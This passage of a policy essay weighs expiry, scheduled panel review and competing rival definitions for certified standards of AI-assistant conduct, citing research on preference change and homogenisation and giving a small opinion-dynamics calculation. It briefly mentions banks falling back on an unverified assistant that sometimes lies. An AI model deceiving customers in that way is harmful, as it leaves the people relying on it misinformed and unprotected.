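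Expiry has other drawbacks. If a certificate lapses before a replacement is ready, a bank might have to switch to an unverified assistant that sometimes lies, leaving its customers less protected. If the regulator extends the old certificate instead, the extension could become permanent. A developer facing a deadline may also prefer to loosen the definition, since the existing proof would still cover a looser one. The regulator could discourage this by requiring as much evidence for loosening a definition as for tightening it.

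Scheduled review is less disruptive because the definition stays in force while a panel examines it, which avoids gaps in protection and unnecessary new proofs. But an inconclusive review leaves the definition in place, and after ten years the reviewers may share the norms they are supposed to examine. Including panelists who have used stricter assistants, or none, would help. The panel could also read the recorded objections and ask whether each one still applies, regardless of how its members now feel about the widower's conversation.

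The original public's view may have been mistaken, so the panel should not restore it automatically. When a person's preference changes, an AI system could follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. A panel has to make the same distinction for a whole society, and deciding which changes are legitimate takes moral argument as well as data.

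If rival definitions stay in use, people can compare them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno predict that AI advice will make people's behaviour most alike where a few similar systems dominate and users have little access to other expertise. They expect a weaker effect where systems differ and users can contest the advice. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

In the earlier equations, a small rival would do little by itself. Suppose 10 per cent of assistants keep the public's original line at 1, the rest use the narrow definition at 0, and people respond to the average. If institutions follow opinion, the public still ends up at 0.1. If the environment stays at 1, the public settles at 0.4 instead of 0.33. The rival would be useful mainly because some people would continue to experience a different standard, which would preserve a comparison group for researchers and an example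 for everyone else.

If assistants used different definitions of harm, developers would have to verify each definition and could share fewer tools, and a bereaved customer's protection would depend on which assistant her bank had chosen. People who chose the strict assistant would also differ from those who did not, which would weaken any comparison between them. A regulator could instead assign new customers to one of the competing assistants at random and let them switch at any time. Researchers could then compare people by the assistant they started with, including those who switched. They could also learn from the switching which definition people preferred after trying it.
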